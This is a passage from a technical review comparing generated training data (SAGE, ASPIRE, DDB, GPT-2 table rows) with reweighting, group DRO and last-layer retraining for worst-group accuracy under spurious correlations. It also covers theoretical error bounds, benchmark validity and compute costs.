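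The rest of the allowance is hard to meet. If half the augmented set is original, the edited texts can be at most about 0.12 from the texts they imitate in total variation. An ideal detector, shown equal numbers of both, would then identify only 56% of them correctly. Generated photographs are usually much easier to detect. But total variation also counts differences that have no effect on the classifier, such as faint traces in the pixels. In their proof, Feder and colleagues first derive a smaller distance, which counts only differences that affect where two classifiers of the chosen type disagree. A generator with a recognisable style can therefore still be useful, unless the classifier learns to combine that style with the spurious feature, as Qraitem and colleagues warn.

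### What the bounds cannot settle

A lower upper bound on error for generated examples doesn't prove that they beat reweighting, because reweighting's actual error might be much lower than its bound.

There is good reason to think that large weights do real harm, though. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the set of possible classifiers includes one that is always wrong, then with a small but fixed probability, the weighted training error of some classifier differs from its true error by at least

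$$\sqrt{\frac{d_2 - 1}{4N}}$$

In the worked example, this is 0.015. It confirms that $d_2$ matters in the worst case but is below the 0.024 penalty for counterfactual examples, so it doesn't settle the comparison either.

They also show the effect in a simulation where the training data are less spread out than the test data. When the training spread was 0.75 times the test spread, the second moment of the weights was finite and reweighting soon produced a good classifier. When it was 0.3 times the test spread, the second moment was infinite, and the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples because a few points far from the centre had enormous weights and determined the result. In a dataset with a spurious correlation, the weights are finite as long as no group is empty, but the 56 waterbirds on land have a similar influence.

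The numbers in the table also apply only to a single classifier chosen before seeing the data. Training selects from many classifiers, which makes both penalties larger. With a million classifiers to choose from, the penalties in the worked example would be about 0.22 and 0.06, and the generator error allowed would rise to 0.16. A neural network can represent far more than a million classifiers, so a threshold such as 0.06 is not a realistic target for a neural network. The trade-off is still a useful guide because reweighting's penalty shrinks with more real data, while the generator's error does not.

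### Filling up the small groups

CATO edits existing examples, but many generators write new ones. Nakada, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Synthetic Oversampling and Augmentation*, analyse what happens when generated examples fill up every group to the size of the largest. For a group with $n_g$ real examples, they define the *imbalance ratio*

$$\rho_g = \frac{\max_{g'} n_{g'} - n_g}{\max_{g'} n_{g'}}$$

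which is the generated share of the group after balancing. For waterbirds on land, it is (3,498 − 56)/3,498, or about 98%. It is 95% for landbirds on water, 70% for waterbirds on water and zero for landbirds on land. Of the 13,992 images in the balanced set, 9,197 would be generated.

Let $R_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss on real examples of group $g$ for a classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $B_g(\theta)$ the expected loss on generated examples of that group minus $R_g(\theta)$. The ideal parameters $\theta_{bal}$ minimise $R_{bal}$, the average of the group losses. According to the first theorem, training on the filled-up data gives parameters $\hat\theta$ with

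$$R_g(\hat\theta) - R_g(\theta_{bal}) \approx -\nabla R_g^{\top} H^{-1} b, \qquad b = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g'} \rho_{g'} \nabla B_{g'}$$

plus a sampling error and smaller terms. $|G|$ is the number of groups, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R_{bal}$.

In the formula, the gradient $\nabla B_{g'}$ describes how the flawed examples of group $g'$ pull on the parameters, and the imbalance ratio scales this pull by the generated share of the group. Multiplying the total pull by $-H^{-1}$ gives the change in the parameters, and $\nabla R_g$ converts that into a change in the loss of group $g$. If the generated examples are harder than real ones but pull the parameters in the same direction, they do no harm to first order.

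A biased generator can lower worst-group accuracy even if it barely changes the average loss. Suppose there is one parameter and two equally weighted groups, with losses $(\theta-1)^2/2$ and $(\theta+1)^2/2$. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where both losses are 0.5. If the generator's bias shifts $\theta$ to 0.1, one loss falls to 0.405 and the other rises to 0.605. The average rises by only 0.005, but the worst group's loss rises by 0.105. The same happens in general because the group gradients cancel out at $\theta_{bal}$, so to first order, any rise in one group's loss is offset by a fall in the others'.

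### Bias and variance

The second theorem covers a further step, in which $N$ extra generated examples go to every group, including the largest. They get a share $\alpha$ of the total weight in the loss, and the filled-up data get the rest. The average loss then exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_g \bigl[(1-\alpha)\rho_g + \alpha\bigr]\beta_g \;+\; (1-\alpha)^2(1-\rho)\frac{s^2}{n} \;+\; \alpha^2\frac{\tilde s^2}{N|G|}$$

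The first term is the generator's *bias*, where $\beta_g$ is roughly the squared length of $\nabla B_g$. The other two terms make up the *variance*, the error from having a finite sample. Here $n$ is the number of real examples, $\rho$ is the average imbalance ratio, and $s^2$ and $\tilde s^2$ measure how much the gradients vary between examples.

More generated examples reduce only the last term. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, the bias is 0.010, and the variance is 0.020 with 1,000 extra examples per group. Ten times as many examples would lower the total from 0.030 to 0.012. Another tenfold increase would lower it to 0.0102, and no amount would bring it below 0.010. With $\alpha = 1/3$, the value in the experiments, the middle term stays at 4/9 of its original size however many examples are generated. The largest group, which needed no generated examples, now has some of the bias too.

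Nakada and colleagues don't compare this with reweighting on the same data, but a rough comparison is possible. If the gradients vary equally in all groups, with standard deviation $s$, reweighting the four Waterbirds groups equally gives an average gradient with variance $s^2/652$, most of which comes from the 56 waterbirds on land. In the theorem, the average gradient over the filled-up data has variance $s^2/13{,}992$, about 21 times smaller. Generation gives a more accurate gradient if its total bias $b$ is smaller than about $0.04s$.

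This may overstate the benefit of generation, because the formula assumes that a generated image reduces variance as much as a real one. If the generator learned about waterbirds on land only from the 56 real images, it reproduces their peculiarities in every picture, and the uncertainty from having so few images becomes part of its bias. To do better than reweighting, a generator needs another source of knowledge. Editing can draw on examples from the common groups, as when CATO's rewrites keep the patient the same and change the style. A pretrained model can also draw on its earlier training.

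The theorems assume that the generator's bias vanishes as the dataset grows, and that the real and generated examples are independent. One way to make them independent is to give half of the real examples to the generator and half to the classifier, but this leaves few examples of a small group. Each half would have only 28 waterbirds on land. The theorems also assume a smooth loss with a single best set of parameters. The paper verifies its conditions for linear and logistic regression, so last-layer retraining fits the theory more closely than training a whole network does.

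### Whether a language model can be accurate enough

Nakada and colleagues support the assumption that the bias vanishes by proving that a sufficiently accurate generator exists. This generator is a transformer, the type of network behind GPT models, that takes $n$ balanced example records in its prompt and generates new ones. The difference between its output distribution and the true distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

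In the paper's model, a record consists of one input value and one label. A hidden subject, such as heart failure, determines which inputs are likely, and a hidden function determines the label. The result depends on the transformer already having a finite list of candidate subjects and functions that includes the right ones, so that it only has to identify them from the examples. If the candidates are distinct enough, the chance of picking the wrong one falls exponentially.

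A pretrained language model may come close to this for common subjects. But the theorem gives no guarantee if the minority group follows a pattern that isn't on the list, however many examples the prompt contains. The theorem also shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that GPT-2 or GPT-4 has learned them.

### Experiments with tables of data

Nakada and colleagues tested generated data on tables rather than text or pictures. They fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on rows written out as sentences, such as "age is 29.0, class is 0.0", and had it write new rows. Three of their datasets have a possible spurious feature:

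- Craft is a simulated table in which one random column has no effect on the label.
- Gender contains facial measurements of men and women, with long hair as the spurious feature.
- Diabetes contains 101,766 hospital records for predicting whether a patient will be readmitted, with the patient's gender as the spurious feature.

The classifier was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, trained on 100 minority rows and between 100 and 1,000 majority rows. The baselines were copying minority rows, SMOTE, and ADASYN, a variant of SMOTE that adds more points where the minority is hardest to classify. Reweighting was not tested, but copying has much the same effect.

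The results below are cross-entropy losses (lower is better), averaged over five runs, with six times as many majority as minority rows. SMOTE's losses on Craft and Diabetes were almost the same as ADASYN's.

| Dataset and group | No new rows | Copies | ADASYN | Generated minority rows | The same, plus extra rows for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft, balanced average | 1.301 | 1.225 | 1.087 | 0.719 | 0.673 |
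| Craft, minority | 2.476 | 2.244 | 1.894 | 0.767 | 0.714 |
| Gender, balanced average | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.108 | 0.102 |
| Gender, minority | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.145 |
| Diabetes, balanced average | 1.833 | 1.728 | 1.463 | 0.903 | 0.844 |
| Diabetes, minority | 3.663 | 3.361 | 2.686 | 0.953 | 0.923 |

Generated rows gave the lowest loss in every case, often by a wide margin. However, GPT-2 was fine-tuned on all the training data, which the baselines did not have. For Craft, that is 5,600 rows, about half of them minority rows, so GPT-2 was trained on roughly 28 times as many minority rows as the classifier and the baselines. This would be impossible with only 100 minority rows, and someone who had 2,800 could train the classifier on them directly. In a separate comparison, classifiers trained on all the original data did better than those trained with generated rows.

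An experiment in the appendix reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The generator learned from only 200 rows, 100 of them from the minority, and its output still beat the baselines. In one version, none of those rows overlapped with the classifier's. In the other, they were drawn at random from the whole training set, so few would have overlapped. Both versions therefore added up to 100 real minority rows beyond the classifier's. It would have been more useful to give the generator and the baselines the same 100 minority rows.

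Cross-entropy also makes the gains hard to interpret, since it heavily penalises confident mistakes. A classifier that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693 in every group. On Diabetes, even the best result in the table is worse than this, and on Craft the best average is only slightly better. The minority loss of 3.663 on Diabetes corresponds to a typical probability of 2.6% for the correct label, and the loss of 0.923 to about 40%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from reduced overconfidence rather than more correct predictions. The results on Gender are more convincing, because all the losses are well below 0.693. None of the figures is a worst-group result, since the minority combines two groups, such as women with short hair and men with long hair.

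A smaller experiment with GPT-4 did measure the error rate, but only over all examples together. GPT-4's prompt contained 20 rows, and the classifiers trained on 50 real rows plus up to 50 generated ones. The error fell from 9.1% to 7.5% on Gender and from 23.9% to 21.0% on diabetes data, while mixup helped little or not at all. These gains are uncertain because there were five runs, with standard deviations of about two to five points. The sample prompt for diabetes also lists pregnancies, plasma glucose and body mass index, which are columns of a widely copied public dataset. If that dataset was in GPT-4's training data, some of the generated rows could be close to real ones it had memorised.

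## Whether generated data raises worst-group accuracy

Several studies of image classifiers measured worst-group accuracy, though the experiments with tabular data did not. Generated images raised it on all the usual benchmarks, in one case by 41 points. However, a large part of that gain came from steps that need no generator, and the best methods that use little compute score about as high.

### How SAGE works

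*SAGE* has the cleanest controls of these studies. Luo and colleagues designed it for datasets where nobody has labelled the spurious feature, even in the validation set. It works as follows:

1. Within each class, cluster the training images by their CLIP features. The clustering method, affinity propagation, picks typical images as cluster centres and settles on the number of clusters itself.
2. Give each cluster a new prompt word, and fine-tune Stable Diffusion with LoRA on prompts that contain the class name and that word.
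3. Merge clusters of the same class if their learned words are nearly identical.
4. Generate as many images as the training set contains, mostly from rare clusters. Train the classifier in the standard way on the real and generated images together.
5. Generate a second, much smaller set with the same number of images for every merged cluster, and refit the last layer on it.

The clusters replace group labels, because images with the same background tend to have similar CLIP features. On Waterbirds, two clusters of only 25 images each contained birds on the unusual background. When Luo and colleagues kept the class name in the prompt but swapped the cluster's word, the background changed.

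In step 4, a merged cluster $G$ with $N(G)$ real images supplies this share of the new ones:

$$P(G) = \frac{1/N(G)}{\sum_{G'} 1/N(G')}$$

Three merged clusters of 1,000, 100 and 25 images get shares of 2%, 20% and 78%. The rule gives a larger share to anything rare, including unusual poses and lighting unrelated to the spurious feature.

Luo and colleagues checked afterwards how well the clusters matched the true spurious features. On average, 93.7% of the images in a Waterbirds cluster had the same background, and 98.2% of those in a CelebA cluster showed people of the same gender. The CelebA result is stronger because treating each class as a single cluster would give 86% on the Waterbirds images they used for this check, but only 58% on CelebA.

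### What each step adds

These tests use a different version of MetaShift from the indoor and outdoor one described earlier. The training set has only 1,024 images, with cats on beds or sofas and dogs near benches or bikes. Every test image has a shelf in the background, so worst-group accuracy is the lower of the cat and dog accuracies.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for the full method and for parts of it:

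| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Standard, with untargeted images added | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Standard, with targeted images added | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Standard, then last layer refitted on real training images | 80.8% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| Standard, then last layer refitted on generated images | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
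| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%. That means about 1,080 more errors on the 19,962 test portraits, but at least 74 more correct labels among the 180 blond men. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 points on MetaShift, because their test sets contain many more unusual settings than their training sets.

Refitting the last layer produced most of the improvement. Without any generated images in the main training set, it accounted for 78% of the full gain on Waterbirds, 85% on CelebA and 62% on MetaShift. Some of this gain doesn't require a generator. Luo and colleagues also refitted the last layer on the same number of real training images, using the same merged clusters. The full method beat that version by 8.7 points on Waterbirds, 16.7 on CelebA and 11.2 on MetaShift, which is a fairer measure of the generator's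 contribution.

Adding targeted images to the main training set raised worst-group accuracy by only 4.3 points, although Luo and colleagues estimate that it increased the share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 21.6% and the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5%. The background still matched the bird in about two thirds of the combined images. The network could also have learned to use the background only in real images, the shortcut that Qraitem and colleagues warned about.

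DDB also trains on real and generated images together, and its higher score on Waterbirds (93.0%) may come partly from how it weights them. Yazdan Parast and colleagues add a separate average loss for each class's generated images, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 10. Even with a factor of 1, the generated images get two thirds of the total weight, however few there are.

The targeted and untargeted images differ in more than targeting, because the untargeted images came from Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues measured the two effects separately on Waterbirds. With the fine-tuned generator, worst-group accuracy was 75.6% when they sampled clusters in proportion to size, 76.1% when they sampled clusters equally, and 77.5% when they favoured rare clusters. So most of the seven-point difference between targeted and untargeted images came from using images that resemble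 the training data, and about two points came from favouring rare clusters.

Those two points are within the noise, since the baseline's standard deviation over three runs was 4.2 points on Waterbirds, about as large as the whole gain from adding targeted images. The amount of generated data had a larger effect. Adding a quarter as many generated images as real ones lowered worst-group accuracy to 65.9%, adding half as many left it at 73.2%, and only adding an equal number improved it. Luo and colleagues did not try larger amounts.

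On photographs of skin lesions, where hair and gel bubbles are spurious features, SAGE reached a ROC-AUC of 57.8%, compared with 38.9% for standard training and 55.1% for the best earlier method. Random guessing would score 50%, so even SAGE would be of little practical use on this task.

### Real or generated images for the last layer

In SAGE's comparison, refitting the last layer on generated images gave results 5 to 10 points better than refitting it on real training images. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in which real images were kept from the larger clusters. Another likely reason is that the network had already fitted the real images, so its features for them were unusually clean.

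Some of the advantage of generated images may come from their being new to the network, in which case new real images would have the same benefit. Results for Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) provide some evidence for this. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists DFR's worst-group accuracy with training images as 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. Its published scores with unseen validation images are higher, at 92.9% and 88.3%.

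Luo and colleagues compared generated images with new real ones by refitting the last layer on validation images with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.7% with the real images and at most 88.6% with the generated ones. On CelebA, it was 62.8% with the real images and up to 82.6% with the generated ones.

The CelebA result makes generated images look much better than they are, because the DFR score they are compared with, 62.8%, is more than 25 points below DFR's published score. Luo and colleagues used a simplified version of DFR that fits the last layer only once and omits the penalty on its weights. When the published DFR scores are used instead, real validation images give higher worst-group accuracy than generated ones on both datasets. On MetaShift, real and generated images perform about equally, at 72.8% and 73.4%.

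The same weak baseline affects another of their results. They still refit the last layer on real validation images, but used a network trained on both real and generated images. This raised worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 7.9 on MetaShift and 18.5 on CelebA. If the CelebA baseline was again 62.8%, the new network reached about 81%, still well below the 88.3% that DFR achieved with an ordinary network. Much of the 18.5-point gain may therefore have made up for the simplified refit.

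The number of generated images also matters in this step. On MetaShift, two images per merged cluster gave 62.6%, worse than not refitting, while four gave 68.5% and six gave 73.4%. On Waterbirds and CelebA, 12 per cluster did better than 8 or 16. Luo and colleagues used 16 for their main results, which supports their statement that they fixed the number in advance. Without group labels, a user has no reliable way to find the best number.

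### Generated images combined with other training methods

Ghosh and colleagues added generated images to nine training methods on four datasets, for a total of 36 comparisons. Untargeted images from a diffusion model raised average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy in all 36, so someone who checked only the average would miss the harm.

ASPIRE's images raised worst-group accuracy in every comparison. The gains were smaller for methods that already worked well:

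| Training method | Waterbirds alone | Waterbirds with ASPIRE | CelebA alone | CelebA with ASPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.4% | 78.7% | 43.4% | 50.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 90.2% | 81.1% | 85.7% |
| Discarding images until groups are equal | 88.9% | 90.7% | 86.2% | 88.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 90.1% |

Discarding images from the common groups was far more effective than adding ASPIRE's images to standard training, although discarding images requires group labels. ASPIRE's largest gain, 37.5 points over standard training on Hard ImageNet, came mostly from Just Train Twice, which reached 63.5% there on its own. Adding ASPIRE raised that by only 1.7 points.

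Errors in the generated labels could also make it risky to combine generated data with group DRO. When Jo and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the training labels in Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%. Group DRO sets its weights using the loss, which wrong labels raise. ASPIRE's results show that combining the two can work, but the benefit might disappear if the generator mislabels many examples.

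### Generators beside the best cheap methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 raise worst-group accuracy without new images, and some need very little extra computing. Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, reweights the training images before a single round of standard training. It compares them with validation images from the minority groups, within each class, and asks how cheaply one set could be transformed into the other. This cost, known as optimal transport, gives each training image a score $f_i$ that is low if the image resembles the minority images. The weight of the image is then

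$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal. On Waterbirds, the average waterbird on land gets 10.2 times the weight it would have if all images counted equally, and the average landbird on land gets 0.3 times. Weights also differ within groups, so a waterbird photographed at the edge of a lake counts more than one on open water. Computing the scores takes seconds.

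*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCER, which changes the loss instead. SCER averages each group's features during training. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water gives a spurious direction, and the difference between those for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a core direction. The loss penalises the classifier for relying on the spurious direction and rewards it for relying on the core one. SCER needs group labels for the training set.

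Other methods need no group labels. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) split each class into images the network classifies correctly and images it gets wrong, then train a separate output for each part. The method relies on mistakes coming mostly from the minority groups. For example, if 95% of images have the usual pairing of class and background and the network follows the background 98% of the time, 72% of its mistakes are minority images. On Waterbirds, the misclassified part contained 82% of the landbirds on water. ExMap, an earlier method, clusters heat maps of the image regions that influenced the classifier and treats the clusters as groups.

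The table compares these methods with the image generators. The ExMap scores come from the comparison by Garg and colleagues, and the group DRO scores come from the one by Jo and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels used | Generated images | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (in SAGE) | None | No | 73.2% | 44.6% | 95.5% |
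| ASPIRE | None, apart from group sizes | Yes | 78.7% | 50.5% | 95.4% |
| SAGE | None | Yes | 89.5% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Garg and colleagues | None | No | 88.0% | 86.1% | 88.4% |
| ExMap | None | No | 92.5% | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| DDB | Validation | Yes | 93.0% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Validation | No | 92.9% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| POTER | Validation | No | 90.9% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
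| Clustered DreamBooth | Training | Yes | 88.1% | 84.1% | – |
| Group DRO | Training | No | 90.6% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Group DRO with ASPIRE | Training | Yes | 92.8% | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| SCER | Training | No | 91.2% | 91.4% | 92.7% |

Generated images give no consistent advantage over methods that use the same labels. Luo and colleagues write that SAGE outperforms all earlier methods that don't use group labels, but their comparison leaves out ExMap, which scores three points higher than SAGE on Waterbirds and about one point lower on CelebA. DDB and DFR are nearly equal on Waterbirds, and DFR is better on CelebA in both worst-group and average accuracy. Clustered DreamBooth uses group labels for every training image but scores lower than group DRO on both datasets.

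Preprocessing that takes little compute can also come close to SAGE's gain on Waterbirds. Holstege and colleagues whitened a trained network's features, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance, and then refitted the last layer. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points compared with refitting without whitening. SAGE gained 16.3 points, but over a different baseline. Whitening needs no group labels or new images, but it helps only if the spurious feature is one of the high-variance directions.

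Generators appear to do better on MetaShift, where DDB reached 81.2% worst-group accuracy and SAGE 79.1%, compared with 72.8% for DFR. Reweighting has few useful examples to draw on in this dataset, because it is small and no training image shows an animal by a shelf. But Decompose-and-Compose, which combines the object from one training image with the surroundings of another, reached 78.3% without a trained generator.

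### Small test groups and unstable baselines

Many differences in the table are too small to interpret. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so misclassifying one more lowers accuracy on that group by over half a percentage point. At an accuracy of 86%, the standard error from the choice of test images is about 2.6 points. It is about 1.2 points for the 642 waterbirds on land and nearly 3 points for the 201 cats in MetaShift. The margins of error in most papers cover only the variation between training runs. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise because all the methods use the same test images, but a lead of one or two points on CelebA is still weak evidence that one method is better.

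The same method's worst-group accuracy can also vary widely between papers. For group DRO on Waterbirds, Park and colleagues list 78.6%, from a benchmark that Yang and colleagues ran, while Ghosh and colleagues list 91.4%. DFR scores 80.5% on CelebA in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison and 88.3% in its original paper. Scores for standard training on CelebA range from 40.3% to 62.6%. These differences are larger than most gaps between the leading methods, so much of a large gain that a paper reports over its own baseline may come from a low baseline score.

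### Worst-group accuracy on text

The studies of text generators in earlier sections mostly used measures other than worst-group accuracy, such as challenge sets, consistency and F1 scores. UNMASK reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on CivilComments, but its classifier did not train on generated text.

Methods that add no generated text show what a generator would have to beat. Park and colleagues compared several that use group labels for the training set, all with BERT:

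| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 66.8% |
| Drawing examples equally from all groups | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| LISA | 73.7% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| SCER | 74.0% | 76.8% |

On CivilComments, sampling all groups equally came within a point of the best result, and the standard deviation of SCER's score was 1.0 point. POTER, which used group labels only for the validation set, reached 71.0% on a somewhat different version of the dataset. A text generator would therefore need to reach about 74% on CivilComments and 77% on MultiNLI to improve on existing methods.

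There is some reason to expect smaller gains for text than for images. The rarest groups in CivilComments and MultiNLI have at least 1,000 examples, and reweighting is harder to beat when the rare groups are larger, according to Feder and colleagues' error bounds. The scores in the table are still far from perfect, so something other than the number of rare examples must be limiting these classifiers. Varied generated text could help if the rare examples are too similar to one another, but not if the problem is doubtful labels, which are common for toxic comments.

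A direct test would be to add new entailments containing negation words to MultiNLI and compare the result with sampling the existing ones more often. Both versions should have the same share of each group, so that any difference comes from the new text.

### Whether the benchmarks measure the right thing

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the usual benchmarks often give conflicting results about which methods work. They analysed Yang and colleagues' results for 22 methods. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different settings. Even the results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly.

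One proposal is that a useful benchmark should meet three requirements. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different worst-group scores. And the benchmark should rank methods in much the same order as other benchmarks where the spurious correlation causes similar difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, they train one classifier in the standard way ($M_{ERM}$) and one with reweighting ($M_{RW}$), then compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

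$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{worst} \mid X_{worst}, M_{RW})}{P(Y_{worst} \mid X_{worst}, M_{ERM})}$$

A high $K$ means that penalising the shortcut helps a lot. When Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds, $K$ changed as it should: it rose as they strengthened the correlation between birds and backgrounds, and fell when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

In the table, the spread across groups is the standard deviation of the group accuracies under standard training, and the spread across methods is the standard deviation of the methods' worst-group accuracies. Agreement with similar benchmarks measures how quickly the correlation between two benchmarks' scores falls as the difference between their values of $K$ grows. A higher number is better, and a number near zero means that benchmarks with similar values of $K$ agree no more than those with different values.

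| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift (indoor and outdoor) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds and CelebA do well on all three requirements, which makes the image results more credible. MultiNLI fails the third. Its negative $K$ suggests that the link between negation and contradiction is not the main reason for errors in the worst group. Holstege and colleagues similarly found that whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words carry information that a classifier needs. However, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by nine points, so the correlation must matter to some extent.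 This gain is compatible with a negative $K$ because $K$ depends on probabilities, and a classifier can make fewer mistakes but be more confident in each.

A high score on MultiNLI is therefore weak evidence that a method corrects spurious correlations in general. Bell and colleagues recommend that practitioners measure $K$ on their own data and choose a method that did well on the benchmark with the closest $K$. These values don't apply to the MetaShift results of SAGE and DDB, which come from the version with shelves.

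$K$ is also of little use for judging datasets in which a group is missing altogether, because it is high only where reweighting works, and reweighting must fail on these datasets. Generators should have their clearest advantage there, but better training methods can help too. When Park and colleagues removed one group from a dataset of coloured digits, where colour is the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 9.7% with standard training, 13.5% with LISA, 44.1% with group DRO and 59.6% with SCER. About a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, which puts the practical limit at about 75%, so SCER closed most of the gap between standard training and that limit without any examples of the missing group.

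## What generation costs in compute and complexity

On most benchmarks, generated images raise worst-group accuracy about as much as the best low-compute methods do, so the choice between them depends partly on compute and complexity. The generator is usually larger than the classifier. GPT-2 large, which Wu and colleagues used to write sentence pairs, has about seven times as many parameters as BERT-base, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 40 times as many as ResNet-50. Generation also makes the pipeline more complex by adding models, filters and settings. The classifier stays the same size, so a ResNet-50 trained on generated images labels a new photograph as quickly as one trained on real images alone, and developers need the extra compute for generation only once.

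### Parts and settings

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tuned four settings for standard training: the learning rate, the penalty on large parameters, the batch size and when to stop. They counted the same four for sampling all groups equally and for discarding examples until the groups are equal in size. Group DRO had one extra setting, and Just Train Twice had two extra.

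SAGE adds at least 13 settings to the classifier's own: two for clustering, one for merging clusters, six for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, two for generating each image and two for the numbers of images. Luo and colleagues kept most of these the same for all datasets, but varied the threshold for merging clusters and the number of images per merged cluster. They give no rule for choosing either on a new dataset.

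Besides the final classifier, Wu and colleagues' pipeline uses a generator and two models that help filter its output. Its settings include the weights of two penalties, the confidence threshold for labels and the number of suspect features to list. A mistake in any of these models or settings ends up in the training data, and the training loss can be low despite it.

### GPU hours for fine-tuned generators

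For each of SNLI and MultiNLI, Wu and colleagues needed about 24 hours to train the generator and 35 hours to sample from it on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). About 800,000 of the 5 million pairs from the SNLI generator passed both filters, so the process yielded roughly 14,000 usable pairs per GPU hour of training and sampling.

Retraining the generator to avoid suspect features saved compute. Without retraining, sampling the same number of usable pairs would have taken about 93 hours instead of 35.

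The 59 hours do not include training the two filter models. The final classifier also takes longer to train, because the new datasets are 1.7 times (SNLI) and 1.9 times (MultiNLI) as large as the originals. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on SNLI-hard and 4.2 points on the suite of challenge sets, or 0.04 and 0.07 points per GPU hour. Swapping premise and hypothesis, which requires no generator, raised the suite average by 1.2 points over a different baseline.

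Luo and colleagues used RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. The table shows their GPU hours and the gain in worst-group accuracy per hour. The real-image control is standard training followed by refitting the last layer on real training images.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Sampling | Total | Points per hour over standard training | Points per hour over the real-image control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
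| Waterbirds | 16 | 1 | 17 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| CelebA | 128 | 24 | 152 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| MetaShift | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 1.75 | 1.32 |

CelebA has the smallest gain per hour but the largest total gain, 41 points over standard training, which may well justify a one-off run of 152 hours.

The last column slightly favors the control, because its merged clusters also come from the fine-tuned generator. Luo and colleagues did not try merging the clusters by their CLIP features, which would not require the generator.

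Luo and colleagues put the added time for generation at about 6% on Waterbirds and MetaShift and 16% on CelebA. These figures are the sampling hours divided by the total hours. They don't count fine-tuning as added time because SAGE needs the fine-tuned generator anyway, to make the small set of images for the last layer. That is reasonable for someone who has already fine-tuned the generator and is deciding whether to generate training images as well. On Waterbirds, the extra hour of sampling raised worst-group accuracy by 3.6 points. For someone deciding whether to use a generator at all, the added time is the full 17 hours, plus the time to train the classifier on twice as many images.

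The compute needed is also hard to predict for a new dataset. CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, but fine-tuning took only eight times as long. Fine-tuning time follows the number of clusters more closely, possibly because fine-tuning draws equally from all clusters, whatever their size. When Luo and colleagues clustered the training and validation images together, they got 180 clusters for Waterbirds, 1,089 for CelebA and 113 for MetaShift.

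### Balancing can save compute

Idrissi and colleagues compared the cheaper methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments:

| Method | Minutes per pass through the data | Worst-group accuracy, average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39 | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 74 | 74.1% |
| Sampling all groups equally | 33 | 78.4% |
| Discarding examples until groups are equal | 5 | 78.8% |
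| Group DRO | 39 | 80.5% |

Discarding examples raised worst-group accuracy by 5.3 points and cut training time by almost 90%. Gain per GPU hour is not a meaningful measure here because the method saves GPU hours. Last-layer retraining adds only minutes, even for the large ImageNet-trained networks that Kirichenko and colleagues made less reliant on backgrounds and textures.

Tuning can take far more compute than a single training run. For each method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues trained 50 random combinations of settings five times each, or 250 runs, and chose the best combination by worst-group accuracy on validation data. With this search, standard training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 73.2% and 44.6% for the standard training in SAGE's comparison. Tuning alone thus recovered most of SAGE's gain on both datasets.

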